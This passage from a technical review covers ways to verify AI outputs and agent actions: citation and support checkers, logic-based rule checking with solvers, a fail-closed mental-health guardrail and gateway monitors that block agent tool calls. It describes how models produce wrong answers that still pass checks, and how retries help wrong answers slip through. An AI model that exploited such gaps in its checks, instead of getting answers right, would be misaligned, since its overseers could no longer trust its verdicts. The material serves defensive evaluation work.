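OpenEvidence, a RAG product that many US physicians use, does well at citing sources that exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed fabrications among 4,979 of its citations, but they did not test whether the references supported the answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which tool wrote which answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points.

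That result measures preference and gives no error rate. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. A contested study using benchmark questions had favoured the general-purpose models, according to Spichak's article on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR.

### Figures from company filings

In finance, a typical retrieval error is a real figure from the wrong year. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, gives a score of zero to any answer that uses the wrong filing or fiscal period, however good the rest is.

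*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested how models fail even when the right page is in the prompt. Ten open models, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, answered 1,000 questions about US company filings. Each question came with three pages, and for 875 questions one of those pages contained the answer. The model had to give the number, the page and a quotation. Software accepted an answer if the quotation appeared on that page and contained the number.

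The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly with valid evidence. Another 36 of its answers to these questions passed every check but were wrong, which is about 5% of the answers that passed. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share was 23%. Across all ten models, 57% of the wrong answers that passed had the right digits at the wrong scale, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% came from the wrong period or column of the correct line. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B quoted a line of four figures from a Bank of America filing and picked −2,874 when the answer was 3,145.

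Retrying after a failed check never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For Phi-4 it added 16 wrong answers, because a model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Nandula suggests requiring the quotation to include the column heading and the statement of units, so that software can check how they relate to the figure. Larger commercial models may make fewer of these mistakes, but any they made would pass the check in the same way.

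### How accurate support checkers are

Researchers usually test a support checker by comparing its verdicts with experts' labels. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Raw agreement has the same weakness as overall accuracy, because a checker that accepts everything scores well when most claims have support. Many papers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

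*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side assigns the label "supported". Perfect agreement gives 1, and the checker that accepts everything scores 0.

By this measure, good checkers agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0.86 and 0.81 against two human annotators, who scored 0.85 against each other. The sample was only 70 claims, and both annotators co-wrote the paper. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, found a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert. In *FACTUM* (2026), an older Llama model scored 0.68, compared with 0.71 between two human assessors.

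Kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Liu and colleagues could count each separately because they planted the errors in their legal excerpts. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error, so precision would be lower in a law firm whose drafts contain fewer mistakes.

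GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. A plain text search would catch every altered quotation if it had the full judgment, so a firm should not rely on a model for that check. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because free copies of judgments often lack page numbers.

Adding more checkers does not show which of them is right. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between eight LLM judges on factual support, which suggests that a cheap one may be good enough. But the labels came from a council of six language models, which may all share a mistake. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among checkers has the same weakness and that only expert-labelled examples can correct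 it.

### Twenty claims in one answer

A high success rate for single claims can still leave many answers with an error. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each has a 98% chance of being supported by its source, and the claims are independent. The chance that all 20 have support is

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

so one answer in three contains at least one unsupported claim. For 95% of answers to be free of them, each claim would need a 99.7% chance. Length therefore matters when comparing products. Westlaw's answers in the Stanford test averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI 219, which Magesh and colleagues give as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate.

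Claims in the same answer are rarely independent, because they often rest on the same passages. This dependence affects how many answers contain unsupported claims, but not the average number of such claims. If each answer makes 20 claims and each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the average is 0.4 per answer, or 40 in every 100 answers.

| How the unsupported claims fall | Answers with full support, out of 100 |
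|---|---:|
| Never two in the same answer | 60 |
| Independently | 67 |
| Mostly in answers where the search failed | 82 |
| All 20 claims of an answer fail together | 98 |

The third row assumes that the search misses a key document for one question in ten. Claims then have support 84.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% after a good search, which still averages 98%. The share of answers with full support is

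0.9 × 0.995<sup>20</sup> + 0.1 × 0.845<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82

After a failed search, 97% of answers contain an unsupported claim. Detecting failed searches and referring those questions to a person would do more good than slightly improving every claim.

Das and colleagues' counts show this clustering. Their keyword-search system with the small Llama model produced 154 unsupported claims on the civil code, about 15% of all its claims there. If these had occurred independently across answers of average length, about 63% of answers would have contained at least one, but only 46% did. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, the same calculation gives 29%, but the actual figure was 20%. Differences in answer length explain a few percentage points of each gap.

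A support checker can remove unsupported claims before the user sees them, but its mistakes add up over 20 claims. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones, and that claims are again independent. If the system deletes every claim the checker rejects, 96% of answers contain no unsupported claim, but 63% lose at least one supported claim. Statistical methods can set the checker's threshold to limit the unsupported claims that get through, usually by deleting more claims. If the warning about kidney function is deleted, the examplin patient won't see it, even though every sentence in the message she receives has a source.

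## Checking answers against rules written in logic

A support checker can only estimate whether a passage backs a claim. When the passage states a rule, a program can work out what follows from the rule and prove the result. But the rule and the answer both start as ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to translate both into logic first, and the proof doesn't show that either translation is correct.

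### Two translations and the proof between them

Suppose the message to the patient taking examplin reads "carry on with two tablets, morning and evening". A symbolic rule layer checks it in three steps.

1. **Policy into logic.** Before the service opens, someone rewrites the dosing sheet as statements about variables, such as "if *k* < *T*, then *d* ≤ 1,000". Autoformalization means giving this job to a language model.
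2. **Answer into facts.** For each message, a fact extractor works out what the text asserts. Four tablets of 500 mg make *d* = 2,000. The laboratory record supplies *k*.
3. **Proof.** The rules and facts go to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Here they cannot, so the solver has proved that the message breaks the rule.

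To prove that a claim *C* follows from rules *M* and facts *P*, the software gives the solver *M*, *P* and "not *C*". If no values of the variables make all three true, *C* must hold whenever *M* and *P* do.

The solver cannot detect a mistake in either translation. If the first step lost the kidney condition, the solver will correctly prove that 2,000 mg is permitted. If the tablets also come in a 250 mg strength, the extractor may assume the wrong one, and the solver will reason correctly from the wrong dose. As long as the solver works properly, a verdict can be wrong only if at least one translation is wrong:

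share of wrong verdicts ≤ share of messages that depend on a mistranslated rule + share of messages that the extractor misreads

If these shares are 1% and 3%, up to 4% of verdicts may be wrong, and a better solver would not lower that figure.

### Law that people write as code

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021, leaves the first translation, from statute to code, to people. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a Catala program shows the wording of the statute next to the matching code, so lawyers can check one against the other. The French public finance administration has used Catala to code parts of the country's tax law.

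Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions later, sometimes in another section. In ordinary logic, "every resident pays the charge" and "students do not pay the charge" contradict each other for a resident who is a student. Catala uses what *OpenExempt* (2026) calls prioritized default logic, in which a rule applies unless a higher-priority exception applies.

Programmers can also test such code against results that someone else produced. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a Catala version of France's family benefit rules matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another framework for coding legislation. The survey also mentions an Italian electoral law that can be read in different ways, which give seats to different deputies when applied to the 2022 data. Only one reading reproduces the official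 outcome, and a careful programmer could have chosen the wrong one.

Hand-coding legal rules is slow because few people are fluent in both law and logic, as *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Language models can draft the code much faster. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code may still calculate the wrong tax.

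### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

In Amazon's service, language models write the rules and the customer's experts can correct them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the service's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it splits a policy document into passages and has a language model propose variables and rules for each. Software then merges variables with similar descriptions. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Customers can read the rules in a simple form of English, run test questions and get warnings about contradictions, but reading hundreds of interacting rules is hard.

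An and colleagues illustrate the service with the admission policy of an invented park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount comes with a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their admission in credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives.
- Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
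- A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't afford a low-season visit, but she can if she uses credits. Without credits, her admission is $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. With credits, the admission rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125, but credits that cost her $9 cover $15 of it. She then pays $9 + $23.125 = $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

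The solver found this combination, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, used as LLM judges, both accepted the chatbot's answer. Opus 4.1 assumed that credits would make the visit more expensive because they reduce the discount. Newer models may well get this right.

The solver's result also depends on how the first translation read the policy. "The final expense" could mean what the visitor spends or the price of admission before any saving on credits. The policy also doesn't specify whether a senior can decline the discount, which would help her, because 25% off saves $9.38 and triggers a $10 fee. The cheapest possible visit differs between the four readings:

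| | Discount is automatic | Senior can decline it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tax on what the visitor spends | $35.34 | $34.65 |
| Tax on the price of admission | $35.75 | $35.25 |

If the tax is on the price of admission and the discount is automatic, the chatbot's answer was correct after all. The solver can calculate the result of each reading, but the park has to specify which one it meant.

For the second translation, three language models separately turn the question and answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. The solver then counts how many of the three translations imply "if *P*, then *C*" without contradicting *P*. By default, all three must, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not a misreading that all three share.

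The possible verdicts are listed below, with examples for the examplin rules.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows | "Your kidney result is below the threshold, so 1,000 mg a day is within your limit" |
| Invalid | The opposite follows | "Your kidney result is below the threshold, so 2,000 mg a day is within your limit" |
| Satisfiable | Neither follows | "2,000 mg a day is within your limit", with no kidney result given |
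| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | "Since your limit is 3,000 mg a day, …" |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "You can take two" |
| No translations | No variable fits the text | "Take it with food" |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A message that discusses dozens of drugs |

Once the service has a usable translation, it tests for "impossible" before the other logical verdicts, because anything follows from contradictory statements. It returned "satisfiable" for the park answer, but only "valid" confirms an answer.

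Even a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture, as in the earlier example of the fake doctor's note. If the examplin rules had no variable for extra doses, a message could state the right daily dose, add "take another if you feel unwell" and still count as valid. AWS also warns that one encoded passage may leave the whole message unchecked, including its plain text.

### What "99% soundness" measures

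For Amer and colleagues, a sound guard blocks every forbidden output, but An and colleagues use "soundness" for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The test used 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, of which 377 were valid and 186 were not. The service checked each pair three times, making 1,689 decisions. It approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, was therefore 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

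But 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18. The service also confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (15%). A guard that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would still reach 67%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report recall beside it. They chose the measure because their customers want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval. A bank clerk who sees "valid" on the screen instead needs to know how often that verdict is wrong, which depends on how many wrong answers the chatbot writes. In the test, a third of the answers were not valid. If 10% were not valid and the service performed as before, about one approval in 76 would be wrong.

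The table compares the service with other methods on the same 1,689 decisions. LINC is an earlier research system that also translates text into logic.

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong | Valid answers confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 344 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
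| Three LLM judges, all agreeing | 396 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 671 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The judge with extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, confirmed nearly four times as many valid answers as Amazon's service, and its approvals were wrong slightly more often (7.3% compared with 5.6%). Chance could explain that difference, especially since the service's 10 wrong approvals may come from as few as four test cases. LINC made one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

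Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. The LLM judges showed a similar trade-off when they received the extracted rules. With the source document alone, they wrongly approved 26 answers and confirmed 304 valid ones. With the rules instead of the document, they wrongly approved 18 and confirmed 259. With both, they wrongly approved 37 and confirmed 358.

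The test cases also differ from real mistakes. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing a "yes" to a "no". An and colleagues note that language models may make other kinds of error.

### Vetting the rules and revising the answers

Nobody had corrected the rules in that test. In a smaller study, An and colleagues compared two formalizations of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, an unedited one from language models and one that a person had spent several hours improving. On 62 test decisions, the unedited version approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. The improved version approved 20, all correctly, which raised the share of valid answers it confirmed from 25% to 45.5%. But only 18 of the test answers were invalid, and only about a third of the tests were held back during the editing. Even if all 18 had been held back,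 a system that made no wrong approvals in this test could still wrongly approve up to 15% of invalid answers.

Many of the edits dealt with exceptions. The airline's policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The language models had turned both sentences into unconditional rules. The service therefore labeled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. A coder working in Catala would have made the second rule an exception to the first.

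Other problems were in the policy itself. Passengers may get a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether a passenger who then took the flight still qualifies. The airline has to decide this before anyone can translate the policy into logic correctly.

The service can also send its findings back to the chatbot, which then revises its answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service called valid from 9% to 46%. Some of those approvals may be wrong, because repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. An and colleagues also had other judges assess revised answers from their main test. Their published rates imply that three LLM judges rejected about 43% of the answers the service had approved, and that another judging method rejected about 26%. These figures are not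 error rates, because both methods also make mistakes. Even so, a bank should have people check a sample of revised answers before trusting the approvals.

### Four clinical checks and sixteen facts

A hospital may have no policy document to translate, only clinicians who know what a good reply looks like. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a guardrail for mental-health chatbots with two such clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. The clinicians revised and finalized four checks that the team had drafted from published guidelines:

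- **Crisis resources.** If the user's message signals a crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
- **Referral.** If the severity is moderate or higher, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- **Medication.** The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a drug that it names.
- **Non-reinforcement.** In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target.

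The checks use facts about the message and the reply, such as the user's level of distress or whether the reply names a drug. There are sixteen facts in all. The open model Llama 3.3 70B extracts fifteen of them, and a text search determines whether the reply contains 988 or 911. The first check fires when

(severity = crisis **or** context = self-harm) **and not** (the reply contains 988 or 911)

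Before running any tests, the team used an SMT solver to prove seven properties of the rules. One is that the first check never fires in a conversation about disordered eating below crisis level, an exception that one of the clinicians had requested. A separate program went through all 393,216 combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome. These results hold for every conversation, provided the facts are right. Ordinary code can apply the rules while the chatbot runs, without the solver. If the clinicians change a rule, the team can repeat the proofs within seconds.

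Lyu and colleagues then gave the same Llama model the text of the rules and used it as a judge. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations (35.4%). For the crisis check, the researchers could compare both methods with the clinicians' labels on 94 messages.

| | Rule layer | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Violations missed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
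| Replies blocked in a sample of harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Demands for a crisis number that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Outcomes that changed across three runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Seconds per conversation | 14.0 | 4.0 |

The judge raised fewer false crisis alarms and was faster, and its outcomes were no less stable. The largest group of disagreements between the two methods was 55 conversations where the judge demanded a crisis number that the reply already contained. When the researchers separately asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognized crisis resource, it answered yes for 54. The rule layer cannot make this mistake, because the text search checks whether a resource is present and code applies the rule. A developer who prefers the judge could add the same search to it.

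The clinicians' labels are uncertain. The two clinicians fully agreed on only 41 of the 94 messages, and the more experienced one's label usually decided the rest. Another clinician might therefore judge some of the "false" alarms to be correct.

### The price of failing closed

Many of the rule layer's unnecessary interventions happen because it fails closed, meaning that it treats whatever the system cannot determine as the dangerous case. If the extractor cannot determine whether a message signals a crisis, the layer treats it as a crisis. It also treats undetermined distress as high and an undetermined topic as self-harm.

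Lyu and colleagues ran the original and revised versions of the rules and extraction prompt on 500 new conversations that began with borderline health questions, chosen to reveal excessive caution. The drawback of the revision was that blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

Because the layer stores facts and rules separately, the researchers could find the cause. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 blocked replies. The new wording of the extraction prompt therefore accounted for 44 of the 50 additional blocks. It narrowed the definition of acute distress, which should have reduced alarms, but the extractor now returned "undetermined" for 56 messages, and the layer blocked the replies to all of them.

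Besides blocking some replies, the layer added a referral to another 364, in 359 cases because the extractor had not determined the user's level of distress or impairment. It left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged. If the layer had treated undetermined facts as harmless, it would have left 471 unchanged and blocked 24. If it had sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person, staff would have received 431 of the 500.

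A team can work out when failing closed is worthwhile. Let *q* be the share of undetermined cases that are truly dangerous, *L* the cost of letting a dangerous case through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing closed costs less on average when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If missing a crisis is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless reply, failing closed (blocking the reply when the check is undetermined) is justified when more than about 1% of undetermined cases are dangerous. Lyu and colleagues don't know that share, and they have no evidence that the policy catches crises that the alternatives would miss. The clinicians saw the drawbacks and chose to keep the policy. The researchers do not consider the layer ready for users.

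A clearer extraction prompt might leave fewer facts undetermined without changing the policy. The prompt did not specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "undetermined". A conversation is also more likely to have an undetermined fact when there are more facts to extract. If each of sixteen facts were undetermined in 5% of conversations, independently of the others, 56% of conversations would have at least one undetermined fact (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>).

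The cautious value is not always clear. If the examplin patient's kidney result is missing and the system assumes poor kidney function, it limits her to 1,000 mg a day. That protects some patients from an overdose but halves the dose of others who need 2,000 mg. Referring such cases to a pharmacist is safer than assuming either poor or normal kidney function.

### What an inspectable verdict gains

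For each verdict, Lyu and colleagues' layer records which checks fired, which facts they used and which of those facts were filled in by the fail-closed policy. If a fact is wrong, the developers work on the extractor. If the facts are right but the clinicians disagree with the result, they change the rule. All 37 of the layer's outcomes that varied between runs could be traced to particular facts, whereas the 30 of the judge's outcomes that varied could not.

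One rule changed in this way after the clinicians' labels differed on a message about self-injury. They differed because the draft did not specify whether self-injury without suicidal intent called for a crisis number. One clinician decided in writing that self-injury did and disordered eating did not. The team added the condition, proved that the exception held and reapplied the rules to the stored facts, which changed five of the 294 outcomes. After the same sentence was added to the judge's instructions, the rule layer fired because of self-harm alone in 36 conversations where the judge did not. The developers could not tell why from the judge's output.

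The record shows how the layer reached a verdict, but a reader still has to check the recorded facts against the conversation. Nobody has tested whether such records help an independent auditor find mistakes.

### Company rules for contracts

Narrow questions seem to help more in contract review. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested a rule layer on non-disclosure agreements by checking five real contracts against 95 guidelines from one company, for 475 decisions. One simplified rule flags a contract if it protects information given orally but doesn't require written confirmation within ten days. A language model answers separately whether the definition of confidential information covers oral information, whether the contract requires written confirmation, and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A solver then combines the answers.

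With GPT-4.1, the system made the right decision 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% when the same model received the guideline and the contract and decided directly. But marking every item as compliant would have scored 86.5%, because only 64 of the 475 items broke a guideline. The published precision and recall imply that the system found about 54 of the 64 violations and wrongly flagged about 20 compliant items, while direct prompting found about 46 and wrongly flagged about 90.

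Nearly half of the gain came from stating the rules more precisely. While building the system, the researchers had a language model rewrite each guideline as an exact condition. Adding that condition to the prompt raised the accuracy of direct prompting from 76.1% to 84.4% in a separate series of runs. The remaining nine points came from splitting the decision into questions and combining the answers with a solver.

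The rule layer was also more consistent. Over ten runs at temperature zero, 97.0% of its decisions never changed. It was right in all ten runs for 92.1% of items, compared with 69.1% for direct prompting. Consistency matters to a legal department that has to explain why it rejected one contract and signed a similar one. The guidelines came from a single company, and Malik and colleagues could not publish them, so nobody else can repeat the test.

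Some products use formal rules without proving anything about the answer. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used Amazon's service to turn accounting and securities requirements into logic, then placed the resulting rules in the prompt of a financial assistant. The assistant got 94.7% of answers factually right, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. No solver checked the answers, so "verified" in the system's full name, Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence, refers to guidance the model may ignore. A buyer should ask whether a solver checks the finished answer.

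*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) openly gives up formal guarantees. The system turns a policy into Python code that sends narrow questions to a small language model. Code can express rules that are awkward to write in a solver's language, such as repeating a check for each section of a long document. The developers can still trace each verdict to the model's answers, but unlike Lyu and colleagues, they cannot prove properties of the whole rule set.

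### Testing whether a translation is faithful

A team can test a translated rule against known outcomes, as the Catala programmers did with the official benefits simulator. Many company policies have no known outcomes to test against, but several methods published in 2026 check for errors without them.

**Round trips.** In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a language model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they are not, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning. *VeriTrans* (2026) also uses a round trip, with an adjustable threshold, to decide which translations to accept.

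Amrollahi and colleagues tested 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Between 45% and 66% passed at first, depending on the model and the type of law. When a rule failed, a language model identified the faulty step and tried to repair it. In the best configuration, where GPT-5.2 translated the rules and Claude Opus 4.6 identified the errors, 91% of traffic rules and 95% of wildlife rules passed.

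A higher pass rate can overstate how much the rules improved. When Claude did all the work, 55% of its repairs for traffic law and 60% for wildlife law were made to the last translation. Those repairs help a rule pass the test but don't change the first logical version, which is the one a company would use.

Round trips also miss any error that survives all three steps. If the first translation drops the kidney condition from the example rule, the English version will read "the daily dose must not exceed 2,000 mg", and the second logical version will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with their English back-translations, and found a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. That model also makes mistakes, but a pass is still only weak evidence that a rule was translated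 correctly.

**Entailment tests.** For a guard, a rule weaker than the policy is a bigger problem than a stricter one, because it lets violations through instead of blocking some permitted outputs. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) therefore has a language model write several candidate rules and a solver order them from strictest to weakest. The search starts with the strictest. At each step, a language model receives the formula for the extra cases a weaker candidate would allow and judges whether the original policy allows them too. If not, the search keeps the stricter rule.

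In one example, the policy required logging for every method of a web interface. Four of ten candidates meant "if there are any methods, all of them have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and all of them have logging". The two versions differ only for an interface with no methods, which the policy was meant to reject. A majority vote would have picked the weaker version, but the entailment test kept the stricter one.

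Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen rule never allows what the policy forbids, as long as the language model never wrongly accepts a weaker rule. A wrong rejection only makes the result stricter than necessary. In a test on 20 cloud-security policies whose candidate rules disagreed, the method always chose a safe rule, while majority voting chose an unsafe rule for five of the 20. When the researchers removed the ordering and asked the same model about each candidate separately, it chose an unsafe rule for five policies and rejected every candidate for six.

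The proof's condition does not always hold. In those tests, the model accepted 30 weaker rules or added requirements. A solver could check 23 of them, and one of those was wrong. In a larger test of 152 policies, the researchers inspected only the 13 cases that a language model had flagged. They confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may be more in the cases they did not inspect. In the other ten flagged cases, every candidate was too weak. The software does not check for this because it assumes that the strictest candidates are strict enough.

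**Comparing independent translations.** Disagreements between models' translations of a law can show lawyers where it needs interpreting. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into logic. For each pair of translations that were similar enough to compare, a solver listed the combinations of conditions that led to different results, and a language model turned some of these into concrete scenarios. Translations with nearly the same structure still gave different results in many cases.

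The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, whereas a scenario lets a lawyer decide the question. The lawyer's decision can then become a test case for every later version of the rules. Comparing the models does not reveal a mistake that all nine make.

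These three methods test the rules but not the fact extractor. To test the extractor, people have to label the individual facts in a sample of real messages, which Lyu and colleagues had not yet done. A developer can also rely less on the extractor by taking facts from structured records where possible, as with the dose field and the laboratory result in the examplin case.

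## Stopping an agent's action before it takes effect

A payment, an order or a change to a patient's record usually reaches other software as structured data. An agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools, proposes such an action by naming a tool and filling in its arguments:

`send_payment(from: "client-104", to: "Northfield Ltd", amount: 9000)`

Ordinary code can read the tool's name and arguments exactly. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) explains that most other facts about an agent's work require a language model to interpret the agent's text. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule such as "no payment above 10,000" exactly, without a language model to extract the facts. Amer and colleagues proved that such exact enforcement is possible for forbidden actions that a monitor can observe and stop.

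### What the guarantee assumes

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the computer scientist James Anderson's criteria for a monitor to agents. Every action must pass through the monitor, which is called *complete mediation*, and the monitor must resist tampering and be small enough to verify. AWS's guarantee covers only its gateway, the service that relays an agent's calls to its tools. If a bank also gives the agent a login to the payment system's website, the guarantee does not cover payments made there.

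The monitor must be able to hold an action until it reaches a decision. Bhat and colleagues' software saves time by running most checks while the model is still writing, but a call that changes data has to wait for the monitor's decision.

The data the monitor consults must also be correct. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may send a report only to the address in a company directory. If the directory entry is wrong, the monitor allows the report to go only to the wrong address. The paper's proofs also assume that tools do only what their descriptions declare. For example, a tool described as looking up share prices must not also place orders.

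### From written instructions to a decision

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for rules about who may do what. The payment cap takes two lines:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 10000 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what it concerns, and `context.input` holds the call's arguments. Cedar allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. It therefore blocks legitimate work when a permit rule is missing, and can let a violation through when a forbid rule is missing.

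AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that converts plain-language instructions into Cedar rules and applies them to each call at the gateway. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the rules must fit a schema generated automatically from the tools' definitions. If a payment tool has no currency field, a cap on payments cannot distinguish 10,000 yen from 10,000 dollars. Before enforcing a rule, a bank can run it in a log-only mode, which records each decision without stopping anything, and count the legitimate payments it would have blocked.

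Translation into Cedar can go wrong like any other translation into logic. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared generated policies with correct ones in 200 cases. Policies that a language model wrote directly were equivalent to the correct version in 132 cases. That number rose to 178 when a reviewer, either a person or another model, first approved each requirement separately and a solver then checked the policy against those requirements.

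Reviewers also have to check the schema. In one example, a music app records "band member" as a general role, so a member of any band can download an album meant for one band. Similarly, a bank that records only "account holder" would let any account holder pay from any account. Later checks use the same vocabulary, so they cannot detect the mistake.

### A hospital policy with 88 rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried this approach on a policy for an agent that works with medical records. Hong and colleagues had generated the policy's 88 rules with language models and written code by hand for 23 of them. They left out ten others that needed medical knowledge, such as the proper dosage units for each drug.

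Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate the policy into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never have an effect, and a second model judged whether the rules matched the original text. The researchers then replayed recordings of Hong and colleagues' agents and counted the runs in which Cedar would have blocked at least one call.

Among the runs that already had the handwritten guardrails, Cedar blocked all 32 in which a user tried to provoke a violation and the agent attempted to change a record. It also blocked 85 of the 86 in which the agent attempted a change during an ordinary task. A policy that blocked every change would block 100% of the runs in both sets, yet Mondl and colleagues treat a high block rate as a sign of broader coverage.

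The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. Some agents may have skipped this step, and others may have obtained a confirmation that the software did not recognise. The published counts do not separate these cases. Cedar also blocked 82 ordinary runs that made no changes, although the paper describes such runs as impossible to block. Rules that limit searches to 50 records and stop the agent after a tool error may explain these blocks.

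With the handwritten guardrails, Hong and colleagues' agents completed 67% of the ordinary tasks. If the recordings come from those runs, Cedar would have interrupted a successful agent in more than a fifth of all ordinary runs. A replay cannot show how many of those tasks the agents would still have completed by asking for confirmation after a refusal.

When a check blocks a live agent's action, the agent can correct itself. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, adding the handwritten checks raised task completion from 59% to 67% for medical records and from 59% to 72% for an in-car assistant. Changes for an airline assistant were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that the error messages helped because they identified the broken rule, so the agent could try a permitted action instead.

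### LeanGuard

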